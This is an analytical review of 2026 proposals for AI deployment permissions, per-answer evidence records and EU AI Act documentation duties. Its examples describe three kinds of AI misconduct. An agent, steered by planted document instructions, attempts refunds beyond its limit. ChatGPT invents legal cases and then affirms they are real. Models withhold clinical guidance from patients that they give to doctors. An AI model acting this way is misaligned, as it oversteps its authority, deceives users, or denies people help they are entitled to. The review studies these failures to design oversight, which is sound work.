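| Update triggers | A version number to compare | A change log, if there is one | The list of triggers, including local changes |

A firm may be unable to complete some entries because its supplier won't answer. For example, it may be unable to find out whether the supplier has changed the safeguards around the model since the test. Reynolds would leave any claim that depends on the answer conditional, so the firm should write "unknown" in the object field rather than assume that nothing has changed.

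## The case for a record that grants permission and can be withdrawn

A lawyer can learn from the employment group's finished record what the tests support, but not whether she may use the assistant on a client's file, who decided that, or who could stop her. Two proposals from 2026 would turn the record into a permission for a named organisation to use a particular system for a particular purpose. The permission would lapse when the grounds for it no longer held.

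Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) reach this idea in *The Open-Box Fallacy* by disputing the view that nobody should use AI for decisions in areas such as health care or credit until someone can explain how the model works inside. They value such explanations as evidence but deny that they should settle the matter. They cite a clinical study that found a 53-point gap between how well researchers could detect hazard information inside a model and how well the model's output reflected it.

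Konrad and colleagues prefer the way societies license surgeons. Hospitals and medical boards let a surgeon operate without a theory of her cognition, relying instead on examinations, supervised practice, monitoring of outcomes, liability and a procedure for withdrawing her authority. Her authority also covers a defined role, which matters even more for AI because its ability varies so much between similar tasks. In a field experiment that Konrad and colleagues cite, AI improved consultants' work on many tasks, but on one harder task, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it.

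The permission therefore belongs to a deployment, not to a model. Each deployment has a "deployer of record", the organisation with primary responsibility for it. If ten hospitals download the same open model, there are ten deployers of record, and each needs its own permission. One hospital might allow the model to draft letters but forbid it to diagnose anyone.

### Six components and a minimum

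Konrad and colleagues propose a six-component measure called Verification Coverage. An assessor scores each component 1 if it is present in the deployment and documented well enough, and 0 otherwise. The table applies Verification Coverage to an invented employer that no longer treats its retention forecast as a measure of diligence and uses it only to screen warehouse applicants.

| Component | What the deployer must show | What the employer has | Score |
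|---|---|---|---|
| Domain Coverage | Real use stays inside the authorised domain | Logs in which 97% of scores concern warehouse applicants | 1 |
| Verifier Strength | Somebody can check the outputs by proof, observation or institutional review | A comparison of forecasts with how long hires stay | 1 |
| Monitoring Maturity | A statistically valid plan would detect failures and drift | A monthly sample with preset error limits | 1 |
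| Accountability Clarity | A named party answers for the deployment | The head of recruitment | 1 |
| Contestability | Affected people can get reasons and appeal | A form letter and no appeal | 0 |
| Revocation Readiness | Triggers, a procedure and a decision-maker exist in advance | A rule that the operations director suspends the model within two days of a breach | 1 |

Write *v*<sub>i</sub> for the score on component *i* and *w*<sub>i</sub> for its weight, with weights that add up to 1. The average and the minimum are

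VC<sub>w</sub> = Σ *w*<sub>i</sub>*v*<sub>i</sub> and VC<sub>min</sub> = min *v*<sub>i</sub>.

With equal weights, the employer averages 5/6, or 83%. If contestability has a weight of only 5%, the average rises to 95%. Permission depends on the minimum score, which is 0 in both cases, so the employer gets no permission until rejected applicants can appeal. Konrad and colleagues allow people to report an average for convenience, but never in place of the six separate scores. Another employer with a good appeals process and no rule for suspending its model would also average 83% with equal weights, but would have a different problem to fix.

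A deployment that scores 1 on everything becomes eligible for approval, but the responsible institution must still decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

### How existing sectors score

Konrad and colleagues also rate the rules and customary practice in five sectors, using high, medium and low instead of 1 and 0. They describe the ratings as illustrative, not as measurements or findings about legal compliance.

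| Sector | Domain | Verifier | Monitoring | Accountability | Contestability | Revocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | High | High | Low | High | Medium | Medium |
| Credit | High | Medium | Low | High | High | Medium |
| Employment | High | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Autonomous systems and critical infrastructure | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Criminal justice | Medium | Low | Low | High | Low | Low |

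Credit does well on contestability because US lenders must give specific reasons for refusing an application. But the public usually can't see whether a lender's model is getting worse, or what would make the lender stop using it. Criminal justice does worst, since judges can consider a defendant's risk of reoffending as scored by commercial tools whose methods are secret. In one study, one such tool, COMPAS, predicted reoffending no better than a simple model with two variables.

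Monitoring is the weak point in medicine. Konrad and colleagues cite a 2024 review of 692 FDA-approved AI devices, which found that the documents for only 62 (9.0%) included a prospective study for post-market surveillance. They say this gap would directly block authorisation under their rule. That goes slightly too far, because a manufacturer might monitor a device without describing the plan in its approval documents. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, a later count that also searched a trial registry and the medical literature, is hardly more reassuring. It links 34 of the devices cleared by December 2025 to registered prospective trials, and only three to evaluations of outcomes such as death or readmission to hospital.

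The three-level ratings don't fit the yes-or-no rule well, because the proposal doesn't specify whether "medium" counts as a yes. If it does, medicine and credit each fail only on monitoring; otherwise, each fails on three components. Every sector has at least one "low", so in all five a deployer would probably have to go beyond current practice to get permission.

### Evidence with an expiry date

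Verification Coverage records whether a deployment has the right institutions around it. *Risk-Based Evaluability Design* (R-BED; Srivastava, 2026), an independent researcher's proposal, works at the level of the individual claim. It keeps the test results, the judgement about what they support and the decision to deploy in three separate records, so that a good test result can't by itself count as permission to deploy.

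Each claim has one of four statuses: supported, refuted, unresolved or not applicable. "Supported" always means supported for stated versions, people, conditions and dates. The deployer also grades how independent the evidence is:

- I0: the team that builds or runs the system produced it.
- I1: a separate team in the same reporting line produced it.
- I2: an internal function with its own reporting line produced it.
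- I3: an outside party with no commercial dependence on the result produced it.

The law firm's test would be I0 if the lawyers who use the assistant also ran it. Independence doesn't make evidence correct, as Srivastava notes, but I0 evidence alone isn't enough when the consequences are severe or irreversible. In those cases the approver must also be someone other than the evaluator or the business owner.

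Every permission has a named authoriser and an end date no later than the hard expiry of any evidence it depends on. The authoriser can allow full deployment, restrict use, pass the decision upwards, order repairs or stop the system.

Srivastava gives the hypothetical example of a customer-service agent that can issue refunds. Testers plant instructions in documents that the agent reads, and in three of 20 tests the agent tries to issue a refund above its limit. This refutes the claim that planted text can't override the refund policy. The testers then force 25 attempts at an excessive refund. None succeeds, but the 95% interval still includes success rates of up to 13.7%, above the 10% maximum the company had set. The claim that the company's server blocks such refunds is therefore unresolved.

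The company adds an independent authorisation check, and a reviewer from outside the build team forces another 60 attempts. Again none goes through, the upper limit falls to 6.0%, and the claim is now supported. The company still can't deploy the agent fully, because it bans all completed unauthorised refunds and has no evidence from realistic operation that the agent won't complete any. It may run a 30-day pilot on 5% of customer requests, with human approval and the server check in place.

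A deployer who copies this method should write down how it calculates the limit. Srivastava notes that 29 clean trials can support a claim of "under 10%", which is true for a one-sided bound like the law firm's. The refund example uses a two-sided interval, which requires 36 clean trials to support the same claim. After 30 clean trials, the claim would therefore be supported under the one-sided bound but unresolved under the two-sided interval.

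R-BED also has a default rule for changes to part of the system. The effect on the evidence depends on how large the change is and how much the evidence relies on that part.

| Size of the change | Evidence depends heavily on the part | Evidence depends on it to some extent | Evidence barely depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | A person checks that the evidence still holds | Nothing happens | Nothing happens |
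| Minor update | The deployer reruns the test | A person checks that the evidence still holds | Nothing happens |
| Major update | The evidence no longer counts | The deployer reruns the test | A person checks that the evidence still holds |

If the law firm's supplier made a major change to the model, the firm's defect counts would become invalid and its claim would go back to unresolved. But to apply the table, the firm has to know about the change and judge its size. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that a company maintaining a proprietary model may update it without notice. Srivastava concedes that the table also doesn't handle a series of small patches that add up to a large change.

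### Safe systems and informative outputs

Engineers have long written arguments for letting a system run. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the safety case in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). A safety case is one kind of assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system meets some requirement. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) lists security cases and reliability cases as other kinds.

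The writer of an assurance case starts with a top claim and keeps breaking it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. Lee and colleagues describe the "argument" as a rule that connects the evidence to the claim, which is more or less what Toulmin called a warrant.

A case that a system is safe can look quite different from a case that its outputs establish something. The law firm could write both cases about the same assistant.

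| Part | Case about the outputs | Case about safety |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | Fewer than 3% of reviewed termination-clause memos have a substantive defect | The assistant does not expose clients to unacceptable harm |
| Smaller claims | The test files resemble future requests; the authority lists are complete; lawyers review as carefully as they did in the test | Client documents stay inside the firm; no memo reaches a court unchecked; the firm can switch the assistant off |
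| Evidence | Scores for 200 requests, sampling records, audits of later reviews | Security tests, filing records, a shutdown drill |

A safety case can succeed when the case for relying on a system's outputs fails, and vice versa. An assistant that leaks confidential documents may still write accurate memos. If lawyers repeat all the research themselves, even a useless memo will do clients little harm, so the system may be acceptably safe although its outputs establish nothing. In the Thai eye-screening trial, specialists re-read every image, which protected patients even where the software was wrong. A deployer therefore can't assume that a safety case filed as its deployment record covers the claims people draw from the outputs.

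Some assurance cases cover both. In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written largely at the US Defense Department, the top claim is that a system will "achieve its intended outcomes without introducing unacceptable risks" while it operates within its defined scope. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which concerns AI with a physical body, comes even closer to a deployment record. It calls for a statement of what the configured system is "supported to do", the tasks and conditions this covers, the evidence for it, and the changes that require restricting or retesting the system.

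Assurance cases are hard to write well for general-purpose AI. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to write a full and correct safety case for the most capable systems. Feakins and colleagues complain that existing attempts mostly base the claim of safety on testers finding nothing wrong with the finished system. Aircraft engineers also test, but they base their argument on the decisions they made throughout the design to reduce danger.

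A deployer can't make that kind of argument about a model it didn't build. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, where they wrote a safety case for a fictional robotics company that wanted an AI agent to write its product code. A safety case for the model as a component would have helped the company, but frontier developers don't currently supply these to customers. The law firm's narrow claim about memos is easier to support, because the firm can count defects without knowing how the developer trained the model.

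### What a yes leaves out

A deployment can score 1 on all six components of Verification Coverage even when its main claim is false. The law firm's reasonable-notice memos failed their test, but the firm could still have a clear scope, a check on every memo, good monitoring, a responsible partner, a complaints procedure and a rule for shutting the assistant off. Konrad and colleagues intend their measure to be used alongside capability scores, so this doesn't contradict their scheme. But a deployer would also need something like R-BED's claim statuses, or it could end up with a well-governed system that gives bad answers.

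Yes-or-no scoring also hides how well each component works. One employer may answer appeals within a week and reverse a fifth of its rejections, while another takes six months and never reverses any. Konrad and colleagues ask deployers to document response times and outcomes, but both employers could still score 1. As Konrad and colleagues argue, nobody can game the minimum by strengthening the other components, but a deployer can still do only as much as it takes to earn a yes on each. Feakins and colleagues describe the same failure in safety engineering as "paper safety", where a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise used to rubber-stamp a decision.

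R-BED makes this harder for safeguards by grading them on four levels: the safeguard exists, someone has reviewed its design, tests show that it works, and an independent party has verified those tests. A human reviewer who can't block or reverse the system's action gets no credit. The extra detail takes more work to produce, and Srivastava says nobody knows how burdensome the records would be at scale.

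The strict minimum can also block a useful system. Suppose a rural clinic screens ten people a week with the eye software and meets every requirement except a statistically valid monitoring plan. If the software's sensitivity fell from 87% to 77%, and disease were as common as in the IDx-DR trial, the clinic would need about eight months of patients to have an 80% chance of noticing the drop, and specialists would have to grade every patient's photographs. Under the strict minimum, the clinic doesn't get permission, even if its patients would otherwise get no screening.

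Konrad and colleagues would have the clinic redesign the deployment, perhaps by sharing a monitoring programme with other clinics, and apply again. R-BED would let the clinic operate under restrictions in the meantime if a proven safeguard protected patients from the most serious errors. R-BED's approach seems better where the alternative is no service. The strict minimum makes more sense for the employer, which can go back to interviewing people while it sets up an appeals process.

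### Who would withdraw the permission

The comparison with surgeons is weakest on revocation. A medical board loses no money when it revokes a surgeon's licence, but many deployers would be licensing their own systems. The head of recruitment who chose the hiring model, and perhaps promised savings from it, has little reason to announce that it doesn't work. Konrad and colleagues want independent evaluators whose disagreements go on the record, and R-BED separates the approver from the business owner in high-consequence cases. These measures help, although everyone involved may still work for the same chief executive.

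Revoking a permission requires someone to act against a system that colleagues already depend on. Expiry dates deal with part of this problem, because someone must sign a new record to keep the system running. R-BED suggests a maximum term of 90 days for the most serious risks and a year for the least serious. Managers could still renew permissions out of habit.

An expiry date also does nothing if the software keeps working after that date. Mukundan and colleagues warn that a limit written only in technical documents may have little effect on how people use an output, and they want restrictions built into interfaces and staff procedures. The law firm could make the assistant refuse new requests once its permission has expired. A clinic would need another way to examine patients before doing the same.

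Nobody appears to have published a trial of Verification Coverage or R-BED, or a case in which a deployer withdrew a permission granted under either. Srivastava states that no part of R-BED has been empirically validated and lists seven hypotheses to test, including whether reviewers would agree on a claim's status.

The nearest thing to a pilot is *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026). The researchers assessed two real systems, one that tagged business documents at a large private company and one that helped a public agency allocate housing assistance. They interviewed the people responsible for each system, examined its data and results, and rated it against a list of good practices. They found specific problems in these systems, and six outside experts gave early support for the method. But the process ends in a report with recommendations, and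 the assessors have no power to stop a system from being used.

Medical devices offer some evidence about real withdrawals, though manufacturers made most of them. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that 43 of 903 AI devices had been recalled, a median of 458 days after approval. A recall may mean correcting a device without taking it out of use. Manufacturers had recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. After adjustment for other differences, the gap was much smaller and very uncertain. For a typical device with no reported problems, the estimated chance of a recall within a year was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one.

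An earlier study, *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, found a similar recall rate of 5.8%, lower than the rate for other devices cleared by the same route. AI devices may be safer, or people may be worse at noticing and reporting their failures. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* gives some reason to suspect the second explanation, because it found that the FDA's adverse event database was missing a lot of data for AI devices and that many of the remaining entries were inaccurate, vague or misleading. A rule that revokes permission based on such reports will often fail to trigger.

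Among the 43 recalled devices in Ren and colleagues' data, the most common problem was usage, which includes people not using the software as the manufacturer expected. It affected 12 devices. A deployer is better placed than a manufacturer to see such problems because they happen in its own clinics and among its staff.

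## The case for showing the grounds with each output

A clinic can list what it means to conclude from an eye-screening result, but a ministry that gives its analysts a general-purpose assistant can't list everything they will ask. *Learning from AVA* (Karnatak, Chatila and colleagues, 2026) studies AVA, a research assistant that answers from World Bank reports. Its users sent 3,797 queries in less than four months, including a question about cycling and walking in Uganda, a request for proxy variables for income in a study of a gas scheme, and a request for a thesis proposal on improving Ghana's government. The employment lawyers in the worked example tested 200 requests of each kind, and at that rate AVA's entire log would have covered 18 kinds of question.

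Several researchers therefore want the support for an answer to appear with the answer, so that the reader can judge it there and then.

### How far one recommendation holds

In *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, Vardi and Sedoc (2026) consider choices between two options for which nobody can look up the right answer. They ask in what range of circumstances a language model's recommendation holds, and call this range its epistemic warrant. The term is narrower than Toulmin's "warrant".

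Suppose a college asks whether laptops or tablets are better for its students, and the model recommends laptops. College students are the focal context, *S*. A refinement is a narrower context within *S*, such as engineering students. An extension is either a broader context that includes *S*, such as all students, or a related context outside it, such as high-school students.

| Category | Where the recommendation is supported | Laptop example | What the college still has to settle |
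|---|---|---|---|
| No warrant | Not even in the focal context | No good basis for either choice | Whether there is any reason to prefer one |
| Conditional | In the focal context, but not in every reasonable refinement | Laptops in general, tablets for art students | Which students will use them |
| Basic | In every reasonable refinement, but not in every reasonable extension | Laptops for all college students, tablets for high-school students | Whether anyone else will use them |
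| Strong | In every reasonable refinement and extension | Laptops throughout | Very little |

Vardi and Sedoc deliberately leave "reasonable" undefined, as philosophers often do with such terms. They require only that people decide whether a variation is reasonable without considering whether it changes the recommendation.

Nobody can observe this warrant directly. Vardi and Sedoc estimate it with a "reliance certificate", which takes about 30 further queries to the model:

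- T0 repeats the original question ten times.
- T1 changes the wording but not the decision, for example by swapping the order of the options or asking which is worse.
- T2 asks about eight narrower contexts.
- T3 asks about eight broader or related contexts.

A recommendation fails a test if the model changes its answer even once. If it fails T0 or T1, it gets "no warrant". If it passes both, failing T2 makes it conditional and failing only T3 makes it basic. It is strong if the model never changes its answer.

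Vardi and Sedoc ran the procedure on 100 everyday and professional questions with seven models. GPT-5.6 Sol's recommendations got "no warrant" on 25 questions and "strong" on 36, while those of the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B got "no warrant" on 81 and "strong" on 15. Asking the models how sure they were would not have given the same information. When asked whether a musician should sell out a 100-seat venue or sell 750 tickets for a 1,000-seat one, two models reported 100% confidence in their answers, but both changed their answers when asked again.

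Another test used 40 questions whose categories experts had set or confirmed in advance. Sol's certificates matched the experts' category 60% of the time and GPT-4.1 nano's 30%, compared with 25% for guessing. For five of the six models in this test, the certificates clearly rose in the order the experts expected. About 21 people also answered each of the 100 original questions, and they tended to agree more when the certificate was stronger. The correlation was between 0.37 and 0.59 for six models and close to zero for Llama 3.1 8B. The T3 results did not significantly improve the prediction of human agreement for any model, so there is little evidence yet that "strong" means more than "basic".

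### Whether a stable preference is a correct one

A reversal is good evidence that something is wrong. If the model recommends laptops when they come first in the question and tablets when they come second, it can't be right both times. Passing is harder to interpret, because a model can be consistently wrong. By Bayes' rule,

odds of being right after passing = odds before × P(pass | right) ÷ P(pass | wrong).

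Suppose 80% of a model's recommendations are right. If 60% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones pass the certificate check, then a recommendation that passes is right 96% of the time. If 60% of the wrong ones also pass, a recommendation that passes is still right only 80% of the time, the same as before the check. To find out which case applies, somebody has to test the certificate on questions with known answers.

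Vardi and Sedoc acknowledge this problem, warning that a "stubborn" model could earn a strong certificate for everything and that an incomplete set of variations can only make a recommendation look better supported than it is. A consistent preference can lack merit, as an audit of hiring by Wilson and Caliskan shows. They compared how three models ranked résumés for nine occupations, changing only the names. The models favoured names associated with White men over names associated with Black men in all 27 comparisons. Swapping two applicants' names would reveal this bias, but the certificate's designer would have to think of including that test, because swapping the applicants' order would not reveal it.

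Human agreement can't settle the matter either. Coal does more environmental damage than solar power for the same energy, yet the score for that question implies that people split 14 to 8, so at least eight of the 22 got it wrong.

The best evidence in the certificate's favour comes from the 30 expert questions that had a preferred answer. Whenever a model's certificate was better than "no warrant", its recommendation agreed with the experts. But these questions had answers clear enough for experts to agree on, so they are probably easier than the ones a deployer worries about. A certificate therefore seems more useful for deciding what to check next than for deciding that no check is needed.

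### What a reader needs in order to rely on an answer

A certificate describes the model's behaviour but not what the reader can see or do. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026) proposes three conditions besides accuracy for justified reliance on a particular answer.

The system must communicate the limits of its competence, a requirement called epistemic humility. One example is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which ChatGPT invented cases for two lawyers' court filing, then said the cases were real when one of the lawyers asked. A warning on the first answer would not have been enough unless the system repeated it in answering the follow-up question.

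The reader must also have epistemic access, meaning the ability to inspect, question and contest the answer. A link to a source doesn't guarantee this. A lawyer can quickly find out that a cited case doesn't exist, but she may need an hour to confirm that a real case doesn't support the sentence citing it.

Finally, the system must not discount people's knowledge or needs because of who they are, a condition called resistance to epistemic injustice. IatroBench tested six models on 60 clinical scenarios. In 22 of them, it presented the same facts as coming from either a patient or a doctor, and the five models in that comparison gave the doctor more complete guidance. In one case, a psychiatrist was told how to reduce a drug dose safely, while the patient was told only to see a professional. The patient could not tell whether the model didn't know the answer or wouldn't give it. An AI judge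 found no harm from withheld help in 73% of the responses that a physician had rated harmful.

All three conditions must hold, as with the strict minimum in Verification Coverage, but nobody has yet said how to score them or where to set the thresholds.

The third condition is the most debatable. If the psychiatrist could check the guidance against good sources, she would seem justified in relying on it even though the model treated the patient badly. In hiring, however, the condition bears directly on the claim, because a ranking that can change with an applicant's name is poor evidence of who is qualified. A deployer can reasonably fix or withdraw a system because it treats people unfairly, without concluding that every answer it gives is unsupported.

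### When the system declines to answer

A system can communicate its limits by abstaining, or declining to answer for lack of evidence. In AVA, a checking model calculates what share of the claims in each draft answer has direct support in the documents and how well different sources agree. If either score is too low, or there is too little evidence, AVA abstains, explains why and suggests other questions.

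When the collection held about 50 reports, AVA declined 40–70% of queries. On 9 July 2025 the team expanded the collection to more than 4,000 reports, and the rate fell below 10% and stayed there. The threshold for answering did not change, so the rate fell because AVA had more reports to draw on.

The abstention rate alone is therefore weak evidence of how cautious a system is. The fall in the rate also doesn't show how many of the additional answers were right, since a larger collection contains more passages that look relevant but aren't. A deployer should record the size of the collection alongside the abstention rate and treat a large change in either as an update trigger.

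In 20 interviews, most users welcomed the refusals, and one called "I don't know" half of the answer. But another threatened to go back to Google, and a third found the phrase rude. Several took a refusal as a sign of a gap in the research. That inference was especially weak in the early weeks, when a refusal might only have meant that the answer wasn't in 50 reports from one institution.

### Citations that do not support the claim

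AVA attaches page-level citations to its factual statements, so a reader can go straight to the passage. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (Ozturk and Aydiner, 2026) proposes a fuller record for each answer. Its open specification describes a single output, whereas a model card describes a model. The record links each claim to a versioned piece of evidence, and if a measurement is missing, the record must give the reason instead of a zero.

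Their specification keeps apart several things that a footnote can blur together:

- The system displayed a source.
- The source supports the claim.
- The model used the source to write the claim.

A model can write a sentence from memory and then find a source that supports it. Ozturk and Aydiner cite a study in which up to 57% of citations did not reflect material the model had relied on. This matters a great deal to a firm that has just added a new ruling to its database and expects the answers to change, though it might not matter to a lawyer who only wants to know whether the sentence is true. One test is to alter the source and see whether the answer changes. When Ozturk and Aydiner tried this in a small experiment on their own system, the answer followed the altered value in all five cases.

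Ozturk and Aydiner work for the company that builds the system they tested, and they deserve credit for publishing so many failures. Their support score counted the words a claim shared with its source. On average, claims that the source contradicted scored higher (0.89) than claims it supported (0.78), because a claim can contradict its source while using nearly all the same words. An example is an answer that gives export growth as 21% when the figure in the report is 12%.

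They also built a detector that compares numbers, dates, names and negations. On test claims written for the purpose, it caught 52 of 59 contradictions and wrongly flagged 3 of 26 supported claims. It did much worse on real answers, where the main version caught 33 of 59 that contained invented material and wrongly flagged 46 of 137 clean ones. This fell short of their target.

In a separate experiment, the search found a passage containing the answer for 221 questions, but for 118 of them the software removed the passage before the text reached the model. A log of retrieved documents would have listed evidence that the model never received. After the team fixed the fault, all 221 passages reached the model, but this doesn't establish that the answers improved.

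The records also had problems. One from the company's live system passed one of six checks and failed three, partly because it had blank fields with no explanation, and the checking software could not complete the other two. Ozturk and Aydiner have not yet tested whether a reviewer could recover the evidence behind an answer after the system has changed, which is when an auditor would most need it.

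### Whether people check the evidence

Evidence shown with an answer protects the reader only if someone looks at it. Seventeen of the 20 AVA users interviewed gave its citations the top score for usefulness, and the other three gave the next highest. But they mostly checked surprising or numerical claims rather than every citation. They reported no mismatches between claims and sources.

Checking only the claims that seem surprising is a sensible way to save time, but it misses errors that sound right. A memo that cites a real case for a slightly wrong proposition may not surprise anyone. The absence of reported mismatches is also weak evidence that the citations are accurate, because people who check few claims will find few errors. Some users concluded much more from the source's reputation than the citation supported. One said that everybody knows the World Bank is a big institution and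 "all the information is correct", but the citation supports only the claim that a World Bank report contains the statement.

AVA also had a randomised trial. The team offered immediate access to 2,212 people and made another 552 wait. Karnatak and colleagues found no significant difference in how much time the two groups said AI saved them at work. The comparison has several weaknesses:

- About 11% of the first group and 22% of the second completed the final survey.
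- In the waiting group, 80% had used another AI service in the past week, so the trial mostly compared AVA with tools such as ChatGPT.
- The trial varied access to the whole product, so it can't isolate the effect of the citations.
- It measured time and output, and did not count the errors that users caught.

The study's more favourable figure, 2.4 to 3.9 hours saved a week, compares people who returned to AVA with people who used it once. Those who returned may have had work better suited to it. By the study's estimates, even their reported savings fell, from about 5.5 hours a week at the start to 4.6 at the end on the lower measure.

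A more direct experiment would give people answers with a few planted errors, show the sources to half of them, and count how many errors each group accepts. Vardi and Sedoc likewise leave open whether people make better decisions when they see a certificate.

Adding an explanation won't necessarily help. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) distinguishes three questions about an explanation: whether it reflects how the model reached its answer, whether people find it understandable, and whether it helps them achieve their goal. An explanation can be clear and persuasive while misrepresenting the model's reasoning.

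Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt suggest slowing the reader down when the evidence is weak or the stakes are high, perhaps by asking them to open the source before they accept the answer. They cite earlier research in which such forced pauses reduced overreliance. They also warn that a pause can backfire if it directs attention to a misleading signal, such as the model's stated confidence.

### What an answer and a deployment record need from each other

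A lawyer cannot tell from the law firm's record whether the memo on her desk is one of the few defective ones. Passages beside each citation would help her check whether the memo describes the cited cases accurately, but they would not reveal a controlling case that the search had missed. The firm's test could reveal such an omission.

Whatever the system displays beside an answer also needs an error rate, measured on many answers. Leaving aside borderline cases, 30% of the real answers in Ozturk and Aydiner's test of their detector contained invented material, and 22% of the 117 answers that the detector did not flag still did. A reader who saw "no contradiction found" would probably assume a much lower rate. If a deployer shows such a message, the check becomes part of the configuration, and its misses and false alarms belong in the deployment record.

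The record in turn depends on information from individual answers. The deployer can use a log of questions, sources, refusals and reversals to see whether staff have started asking about things nobody tested, and to find real cases for the next test. A reviewer can use it to trace a bad decision to the passage it was based on.

A ministry can't test its assistant on every kind of question, but it can test the kinds of support the assistant offers for its answers, which may partly make up for this. It could take a random sample of 200 logged answers, check whether each cited passage supports the statement it is cited for, and record the result as a validated claim about the assistant's citations.

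That claim would average over very different subjects. Infrastructure accounted for 5.7% of AVA's queries, so a sample of 200 would contain about 11 infrastructure queries. Even if the citations in all 11 were sound, the true failure rate for infrastructure questions could be as high as 24% at 95% confidence, so an analyst working on a bridge would still have to open the source.

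## Legal duties to document, and the case against them

Most of the checks described so far depend on an organisation wanting to know the results, as when a ministry samples its assistant's citations to see whether they are correct. A law could require reluctant organisations to run such checks, or at least require somebody to write down what the system is for and how well it works. In 2026 the European Union kept such a law but postponed it, while the United States decided to drop a narrower one.

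### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act puts its main documentation duties on "high-risk" systems, which fall into two groups. The first covers sensitive uses listed in Annex III, including recruitment and credit scoring. The second covers AI in products that an outside body must assess under the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as the one on medical devices. An amendment in July 2026 moved the start of these duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The hiring model would fall under the first date and the eye software under the second. A private law firm's research assistant would probably not be high-risk, because Annex III covers legal research only for courts and similar bodies.

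The duties don't apply to Annex III systems already on the market before the December 2027 deadline unless someone substantially modifies them afterwards. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private employer could therefore keep using a hiring tool launched in 2025 and never receive the documents that the Act requires for a newer one.

The duties start from a system's "intended purpose", which Article 3(12) defines as the use that the provider intends, including its context and conditions, as described in the provider's instructions, technical documentation and promotional or sales material. If a vendor's manual describes a forecast of how long staff will stay, but the vendor promises in its brochure to find hard-working people, then finding hard-working people is probably part of the intended purpose. The Act also requires providers to test high-risk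 systems against metrics that they set in advance and that suit the intended purpose, so this vendor would need a defensible measure of hard work.

Article 13 requires the provider to supply instructions that let the deployer interpret the output and use it properly. They must state the intended purpose, the accuracy the provider tested and users can expect, and any known circumstances that could reduce it. They must also describe foreseeable misuse that could cause harm, the human oversight the system needs and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups. These instructions amount to a good model card that the provider has to write, and like most model cards, they don't show how well the system works on the deployer's own cases.

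Article 26 sets out deployers' own duties. They must follow the instructions, assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to do it, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If they control the input data, they must make sure it is relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose. If they have reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights even when they follow the instructions, they must tell the provider and suspend its use. An employer could meet all these duties without recording that its managers interpret a low score as laziness.

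Article 27 of the EU AI Act comes closest to requiring a deployment record. Before first using a system the article covers, the deployer must assess its effect on fundamental rights. The assessment describes the process in which the deployer will use the system, how long and how often it will do so, who is affected, what could harm them, who oversees the system and how people can complain. The deployer must update it when the facts change. The duty covers only Annex III systems, and it applies mainly to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance.

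None of the three deployers followed so far would have to write this assessment. The eye clinic's software is high-risk under Annex I, hiring by an ordinary private company isn't on the short list, and the law firm's assistant isn't high-risk. A town council that used the hiring model would have to write one, but it could complete every part without stating how often the model's forecast is wrong.

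Under Article 25, a deployer can also become a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. An employer that sets up a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants has probably changed its purpose in this way, and would take on the provider's duties, including testing and technical documentation. The original supplier must help unless it has clearly ruled out turning its product into a high-risk system, so suppliers have an obvious reason to rule it out.

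Article 25 doesn't clearly treat misreading an output as a new purpose. Managers who take a retention forecast as evidence of diligence have changed what the forecast is supposed to show, but they are still using the system to screen applicants, which is what the vendor sold it for.

| Part of a deployment record | What the Act puts in writing | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Intended claim | The provider's intended purpose | What the deployer takes an output to show |
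| Validated claim | The accuracy that the provider tested and that users can expect | Accuracy on the deployer's own cases |
| Evidence | The provider's technical documentation, which authorities can inspect | Any local test |
| Limits | Known conditions that reduce accuracy, and foreseeable misuse | Differences in the deployer's own workflow |
| Configuration | Input requirements and changes the provider planned in advance | The deployer's prompts, connected tools and review procedure |
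| Conditions for review | A duty to suspend a dangerous system, and to update an Article 27 assessment | Named triggers that reopen a particular claim |

The first gap is the most serious because the others follow from it. A deployer that hasn't stated its claim can't tell which local test it needs or which changes should prompt it to test the claim again. The duty to suspend doesn't help much because it concerns danger, so a forecast that is merely useless could stay in service for years.

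### Voluntary guidance and a public register

NIST's guidance fills part of this gap in theory. Under MEASURE 2.5, an organisation should demonstrate that the system it will deploy is "valid and reliable", and document how far the results generalise beyond the conditions in which the technology was developed. But the guidance is voluntary, and nobody checks whether an organisation that cites it has done this work.

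Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard gives public bodies a template for describing tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that deal with the public directly. In each record, the body names the responsible team and explains why it uses the tool, how the output contributes to a decision, what staff do with that output and how people can appeal. It also describes the data, the model's performance and the risks. The government publishes the records, so a journalist or a rejected applicant can read what the department said it was doing.

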